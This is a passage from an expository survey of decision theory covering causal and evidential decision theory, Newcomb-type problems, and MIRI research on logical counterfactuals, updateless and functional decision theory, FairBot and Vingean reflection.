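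This success is limited, as Solomon partly concedes. An agent that becomes confident of taking the envelope also becomes confident that each box holds $50, which makes a box look better again. With a perfect predictor and Solomon's squaring rule, all three options tie when the agent is about 77% sure of taking the envelope, so it may take either the envelope or a box. Risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin either, because at the equilibrium, picking a city seems at least as safe as tossing the coin. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two cases in which a follower of CDT willingly loses money, one with an expected loss from a single choice and the other with a guaranteed loss from a series of choices.

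### The tickle defence

EDT gives stable advice in Death in Damascus. The man has a 10% chance of surviving given that he stays and the same chance given that he goes, but the journey makes going worse. Staying is worth 10 and going is worth 2, however confident he is of doing either. Some evidentialists were more worried about Newcomb's problem, because they thought that taking both boxes was right. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey tried to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both.

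Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely to have the gene, so EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. But the gene affects people's decisions only by making them like cigarettes, and they can notice the liking before they decide. After that, choosing to smoke gives them no more evidence about the gene. Philosophers call this kind of inner sign a *tickle*. Eells argued that a rational agent can always find one, because whatever the predictor in Newcomb's problem has detected must affect the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. Its credence that the million is in the box is then the same whichever option it takes, so EDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000.

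The argument assumes that the agent will have this knowledge by the time it chooses. Skyrms modelled how an agent might get it. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box as long as the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one box than given two. Skyrms assumed that this gap shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of its choice. An undecided agent starts with a large gap, so it moves towards taking one box, which shrinks the gap. When the gap reaches exactly 0.001, the options tie and deliberation stops, leaving the agent almost sure that it will take one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up taking them.

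Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that the agent has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because its choice would still be evidence about the prediction and so it still has something to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the gap keeps closing even while the options are tied. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001, it reverses and becomes certain of taking both.

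The gap may not close, however. David Lewis had objected to Eells that people may not know exactly how strong their desires are, and that other things may influence their choices. Huttegger replies that we should compare decision theories as guides for ideal agents. But he allows that the gap may stay open if an agent believes the predictor knows something about the agent that introspection can't reveal. He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because it expects something other than its own reasons to affect what it does. This is a large exception. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a scan of the agent's brain, which could well show things that introspection misses.

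Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, questions how the gap closes. How it closes makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but it does in Death in Damascus. In the example above, the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9 if he goes there and 0.1 if he stays. If the two credences meet halfway, at 0.5, staying is worth 50 and going is worth 42, so he becomes certain that he will stay. If they meet at 0.1, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 82, so he becomes certain that he will go.

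Khan considers the halfway point more plausible, because the man has no reason to trust one figure more than the other. Even then, the result depends on his initial figures. If they are 0.8 and 0.05, he would go to Aleppo. A follower of CDT would reach an equilibrium between the two cities in either case. EDT could match that only if the gap happened to close just as the man's option-credence reached the right value. Huttegger claimed only a partial reconciliation, and Khan's result suggests that it doesn't extend to unstable problems without special pleading.

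### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

Ahmed's chapter in the collection defends the argument from the one-boxers' riches. Two-boxers often answer that one-boxers had better opportunities, and that we should compare only people whose opaque boxes hold the same amount. Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison has to hold opportunities fixed, but he rejects this way of counting them. Spencer's review, *Newcomb's Problem*, which has the same title as the book, describes Ahmed's alternative. For Ahmed, something is an opportunity for a deliberating agent if the agent's confidence in it depends on what the agent currently intends to do. By this definition, everyone who faces Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor has the same opportunities, so a fair comparison includes them all, and one-boxers do better in it.

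Spencer objects that Ahmed's definition makes opportunities too easy to create. On that definition, you could give poor people the opportunity to become rich by convincing them, falsely, that hard work would do it. And someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 seems better placed than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either of them believes. This is a good objection to using the argument in Newcomb's problem, but Spencer also describes a case to which it doesn't apply. He changes the Frustrater so that, if the predictor expected the envelope, a coin toss decides which box gets the whole $100. Now every agent could have had $100 by taking the right box, so worse opportunities, in either sense, can't explain why anyone ends up poorer. The people who take the envelope still end up richer. If success among people with equal opportunities is a guide to rationality,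 CDT is wrong to forbid taking the envelope, but Spencer leaves open whether any argument of this kind against CDT is sound.

Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who give different treatments to similar patients and see who gets better. To run a similar test on Newcomb's problem, we have to decide what to vary. If we hold the prediction fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes does better. If we vary the decision theory that people follow, and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one box do better. Greene's main premise is that the second experiment is the right test of rationality, because it would be odd for someone's rationality to get in the way of their success once we have set aside ignorance and bad luck.

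When both boxes are transparent, someone who can see the million in one and the $1,000 in the other learns nothing about the contents by choosing, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. But an accurate predictor will rarely have left a million for a person who would do that. The people who get the million are usually those who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see it, and Greene thinks a good decision theory should tell them to. But he does not recommend giving up cigarettes in the smoking case, because following a different decision theory wouldn't change anyone's genes. His test also favours buying Ahmed's coin.

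The natural objection is that being disposed to take one box may have been useful before the prediction, but it is of no use now, when the agent can see that leaving the $1,000 will cost exactly $1,000. Greene reports that Arntzenius called people who would leave it "insane". Greene can reply that this objection merely assumes we should judge acts, but he has not shown that we shouldn't. His pharmacological comparison doesn't settle the question, because a doctor can choose the treatment before the patient gets better or worse, while the agent has to choose after the prediction. Greene also accepts that his experiment does not test an agent's decision theory if the predictor acted before the agent was born, since the theory cannot then have caused the prediction. He finds no existing theory entirely satisfactory, but he mentions functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers were then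 developing, as a possible improvement.

### Whether one-boxing could cause the prediction

So far, the dispute has been about what to do given fixed causal facts. Stern, along with Price and Liu, thinks it is also partly about what the causal facts are.

Stern represents Newcomb's problem with a causal graph, which has arrows from causes to their effects. Something in the agent's past causes both the prediction and, normally, the choice. An *intervention* sets the choice independently of that past, so the choice is no longer connected to the prediction. If choosing is an intervention, taking one box is no evidence that the million is there, and the agent should take both. If the predictor can foresee even the agent's choosing, taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, and on Stern's approach the agent should take only one. He concludes that evidentialists and causalists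 disagree more about the nature of choice than about the norms of rationality.

Gallow thinks this is right about followers of EDT, who should care whether their choices are predictable, but wrong about followers of CDT, who will take both boxes either way. It is also puzzling that the predictor is so often right if rational agents choose unpredictably, and Stern has to say that a rational agent should regard itself as an exception. Schwarz raises a further problem for treating choices as interventions. Suppose the predictor is wrong only when random electrical fluctuations in the brain alter someone's choice. Those fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but they are not something the agent does.

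In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) start from a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett. You find that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. This goes on for months, and you can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though the sender sealed the envelope yesterday. Price and Liu point out that this becomes a Newcomb problem if saying "Click!" costs tuppence each time. Saying nothing always saves tuppence, but people who say "Click!" get fewer bills.

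Price and Liu use the story to ask what makes something a cause. One answer is that *A* causes *B* if, other things being equal, it would be rational for someone who wanted *B* to do *A*. Price had already argued for a modest form of this view in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). On this view, if taking one box is a good way of getting a million, it causes the predictor to have put the million there, and CDT recommends one box as well. If causation is defined in some other way, for instance by requiring that causes never come after their effects, then taking one box causes nothing in the past. But then, they say, it is a mystery why a rational agent should care about causation in that sense. They don't extend the argument to every correlation. People who give up smoking to avoid the cancer gene would get cancer just as often as before, so giving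 up is not a way of avoiding it on any view.

Spencer tries to remove the mystery by supposing that a rational agent wants the option with the highest actual value, where an option's actual value is what the agent *would* get by taking it. You would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in them, so you should take both. Price and Liu, who anticipated this kind of answer, think the word "would" is as much in dispute as "cause", because a one-boxer can say that if you had taken only one box, the predictor would have filled it. Spencer himself leaves open whether the causal reading of "actual value" is defensible. Wolfgang Spohn also thinks causalists should take one box, but for a different reason. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he keeps CDT and adds a model of how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its decision.

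In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow offers causalists a different kind of reply, using a case in which two boxes always have the same contents. Each box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right one. EDT recommends paying up to $90 for the left box, but a friend who could see inside both boxes would think you were wasting your money. Gallow argues that leaning towards the left box raises your rational credence that the boxes hold $100, and that you mistake this for control over their contents.

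That is a plausible account of how self-prediction could mislead someone. It is less effective against Price and Liu, who deny that we can settle what you control before settling what it is rational to do. They can also point out that your friend has seen the money and you haven't, and that everyone who takes the left box for free finds $100 in it.

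## How a machine can reason about its own decision procedure

People can disagree about what you would have found in the opaque box if you had chosen differently. For a computer program, it is hard even to say what "if it had chosen differently" means. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input. With access to its own code and enough time, it can work out that output. Any other output is as impossible as 2 + 2 making 5, but to choose well, the program still has to compare what would follow from each output.

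Nate Soares's talk at Newnham, "What is a what if?", was about theories of counterfactuals for AI, according to MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein set out the problem in their paper on idealized decision theory that July, though the talk may have approached it differently. EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each action. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, calculating that probability means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose the agent would take the best action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Taking that action would then be evidence of damage, so EDT might advise against it.

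CDT avoids the division by treating the action as if nothing had caused it, but this gives a strange result when the same program runs in two places. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting. But two copies of one program with the same input can't act differently, so copies that follow CDT both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

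Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to use *logical counterfactuals*, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. For example, if the shared algorithm gave the output "cooperate", both copies would cooperate. Logical counterfactuals are one of the two ideas behind *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The other is that the agent should choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and keep to it whatever it observes.

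UDT does not count every correlation as a reason to act. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a stock-trading AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the AI would pay when asked, but not both. Once the AI gets the request, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. On average, an AI that pays loses about $100 million, because it nearly always gets the request, while one that refuses loses $600,000. An AI using UDT refuses, because the scandal doesn't depend on what its algorithm does.

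### The five-and-ten problem

An obvious way to turn this into a program is to have the agent prove what follows from each action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can fail in a very simple decision. An agent can take $5 or $10 and is designed to maximize its money. It has access to its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

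If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let *S* be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If *S* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of *S* would then be true because the agent would get $5. The second half would also be true because the agent would not take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true, and the agent can prove this implication by studying its own code.

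By *Löb's theorem* (1955), any sufficiently strong formal system that proves □*P* → *P* also proves *P*, where □*P* means "*P* is provable". The agent's system proves □*S* → *S*, so it proves *S*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no error in logic, and *S* is true because the agent took the $5. Its mistake was to base its choice on *S* when only that choice made *S* true. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search is how the agent finds the proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. Its own example is an agent that fails because a malicious program gives it a proof of this kind, which the agent checks and correctly finds valid.

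Demski and Garrabrant consider two repairs. Making the agent unsure of its situation often fails, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Making it try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, works better, because it then learns that taking $10 brings $10. But a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. For example, an agent applying to be a security guard might face an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might excuse it as an anomaly. If the agent learned from such thefts that stealing is profitable and began to steal regularly, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

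### Slepnev's proof-based agents

*Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, the slides for Vladimir Slepnev's talk, describes agents that search for proofs in a safer order. In the first example, someone offers the agent chocolate. The agent says yes if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic (a standard formal theory of the whole numbers), that saying yes leads to chocolate. Otherwise it says no. If saying yes does lead to chocolate, the proof is easy. If saying no leads to chocolate instead, no such proof can exist, because the agent would act on it and get nothing. The agent therefore says no and gets the chocolate.

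When there are more outcomes, the agent goes through them from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. This solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent first looks for a way to get $10. If it found a spurious proof that taking $5 brings $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, which would contradict the proof. It can, however, find a correct proof that taking $10 brings $10. In the faulty agent, the spurious proof undervalued the $10, so the agent didn't take it and nothing that happened could contradict the proof.

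*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the general argument, which comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. It also shows that the method can fail when evaluating another program's options. For example, a program might always output Low in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Because the program provably never outputs Med, "if it outputs Med, the result is 3" is also provable, and the method may name Med as the program's best option. An agent can use the method to make its own choices, but it isn't a general theory of what would have happened if a program had acted differently.

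Slepnev also applied the method to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The agent first looks for a way to get both the $1,000 and the $1,000,000, and finds no proof that either choice would yield both. It then proves that taking one box yields the $1,000,000, so it takes one box. One premise of the proof is that the prediction matches the choice. Causalists accept that the two will match but deny that they would still have matched if the agent had chosen otherwise. A proof that uses only ordinary "if" statements can't prove them wrong.

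Slepnev wanted to know what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost", and his agents may need unlimited time to search for proofs. Reasoning well about an opponent also isn't always an advantage. In a game he described in 2011, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9. UDT predicts this and writes 1, which is its best option.

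### FairBot and modal agents

Patrick LaVictoire's talk was about programs that prove things about each other. MIRI describes the talk in only one line, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which LaVictoire wrote with Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, gives a fuller account of these programs. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with a trivial difference in its code. Two programs that each try to simulate their opponent would simulate each other forever.

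*FairBot* cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate, although mutual defection seems equally consistent. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the definition of FairBot, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
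2. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, each half is provable: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. Putting these together, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

As in the five-and-ten problem, the proof makes its own conclusion true. Here the agents benefit, because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

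The result assumes that each program can read the other's code perfectly and can search through enough proofs. The search can have a time limit if the limit is long enough. The result also assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, since otherwise FairBot could cooperate with a program that defects. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even, within limits, use different formal systems.

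FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely take 3 instead of 2. *PrudentBot* corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about how their opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. Provability logic gives a mechanical way to work out what any two modal agents will do. As *A primer on provability logic* notes, Slepnev proposed restating UDT in the same logic, so his talk and LaVictoire's were closely related. Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which one modal agent is the best.

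These results don't show that CDT is wrong. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can score more than 2 against it. A follower of CDT who had to submit a program to play against FairBot could therefore submit another FairBot. Defenders and critics of CDT disagree about what to do when the program is already running.

### Successors and copies

Fallenstein's talk, "Vingean reflection", was about a machine that has to trust a more capable successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the abstract of *Vingean reflection*, a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the same subject. If the machine could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so its trust needs a more abstract basis. The paper compares the machine's position to that of the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. They could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov,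 but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe that it would play to win.

Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, where Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. Suppose a machine wants to let its successor do anything the successor has proved safe. The machine must first prove, for every possible act, that if the successor proves the act safe, it is safe. But if both use the same formal system, then by Löb's theorem a proof of any such statement yields a proof that the act is safe, even if the act is dangerous. A machine whose system proves only truths therefore can't prove all of these statements. It could trust a successor with a weaker system, but self-improvement shouldn't require each successor's system to be weaker than the last. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real machines are unlikely to act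 entirely on proofs, but defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes, more practically, that programs which modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification.

Stuart Armstrong's talk was about agents that have copies. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) starts from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday after a fair coin toss. If the coin landed heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it landed tails, she wakes on Monday, forgets having woken, and wakes again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads when she wakes should be ½ or ⅓.

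Armstrong leaves that question aside and asks what she should do. Suppose that every time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She knows that she will make the same choice each time. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to about 67p, because tails lets her win twice. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay no more than 50p. Someone betting just once would pay these same prices with a credence in heads of ⅓ and ½, respectively. In this bet, the apparent disagreement about probability is a difference in what Beauty values.

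Under causal decision theory (CDT), Sleeping Beauty ignores what she does on the other waking because her current choice doesn't cause it. Armstrong's theory allows copies of an agent to treat their decisions as linked, on the grounds that the link is real if they all believe in it. He claims that agents gain by following the theory, but not that it is the ideal one.

Slepnev gave a similar example. To get home, a forgetful driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn off at the next, but can't tell the two junctions apart. A driver who always does the same thing never gets home, while one who tosses a coin at each junction gets home a quarter of the time. Slepnev's agent finds the coin-tossing policy by proving how many of the four possible sequences of tosses lead home.

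*Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals* is a forum thread about a recording from Tel Aviv, which Slepnev described there as "pretty much the same talk" as the one in Cambridge. One commenter disputed that Beauty can do without probabilities, arguing that she could bet on what day it is, and that to bet consistently she has to act as if she had a probability for it. Another replied that this argument requires imagining her choosing differently on the two days, although she is in effect the same program with the same input. This raises Soares's problem of what to make of outputs that a program can't give.

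### Logical induction and functional decision theory

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of how strongly to believe a mathematical statement that one has neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and others at MIRI supplied one in 2016, called *logical induction*. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as credences. The prices must prevent any efficient betting strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use these credences to estimate what its own code will do before the code has finished running.

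The five-and-ten problem has a counterpart in this market. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that can distort the agent's estimates without ever losing money. If the trader bets that a good action would turn out badly, and the agent then avoids that action, the bet is never tested. Occasional random actions again provide some evidence. For agents that search for proofs, the corresponding fix is the "chicken rule": if an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action.

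Learning agents also bear on the tickle defence of EDT. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski suggests that what such an agent learns to do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent or the predictor is better at predicting the agent's choice. If the predictor is better, EDT learns to take one box, and CDT may too, because no experiment would reveal that the choice has no effect on the box. If the agent is at least as good, it learns nothing new about the box from its choice, and both EDT and CDT learn to take two boxes.

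Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares introduced *functional decision theory* (FDT) in 2017, partly to explain UDT to philosophers. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* summarises it as the advice to do whatever would most likely have good results if your decision algorithm recommended it. In Newcomb's problem, the algorithm influences both the choice and the prediction, so an agent following FDT takes one box. In Death in Damascus, the algorithm influences both the man's choice and Death's appointment book, so under FDT he should stay and avoid the journey. In the smoking case, the algorithm does not influence who has the gene, so FDT permits smoking.

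FDT's supporters disagree about how to work out the consequences of an algorithm's output. Garrabrant says in the conversation that FDT's central idea is to think of yourself as an algorithm instead of a physical object. He considers the choice between causal counterfactuals and EDT's conditional probabilities a separate and more controversial question. According to Soares, Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on causal graphs and would prefer something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities.

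Some philosophers criticize FDT's advice. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, FDT and Greene's success-based test both recommend leaving the $1,000 behind. Kocurek reports that Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have described variants in which this advice looks even worse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the advice is correct.

A more technical criticism is that FDT depends on *counterpossibles*, statements about what would happen if something impossible were true. A particular algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it were different is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. Schwarz worries that such suppositions break the rules of probability. If you suppose that a statement and its negation are both true, each should get probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

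Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the problem is solvable. People don't know exactly what algorithm they follow. They can ask what would happen if *whatever algorithm they use* recommended one box, and this is an ordinary possibility, because they might have used a different algorithm. But that reply is least useful for the kind of agent MIRI had in mind, a machine that can read its own source code and is certain which algorithm it runs. For such machines, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The agent's "not" can then behave strangely while the theorist's "not", the one in the rules of probability, behaves as usual. The agent still has to decide which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory of that.
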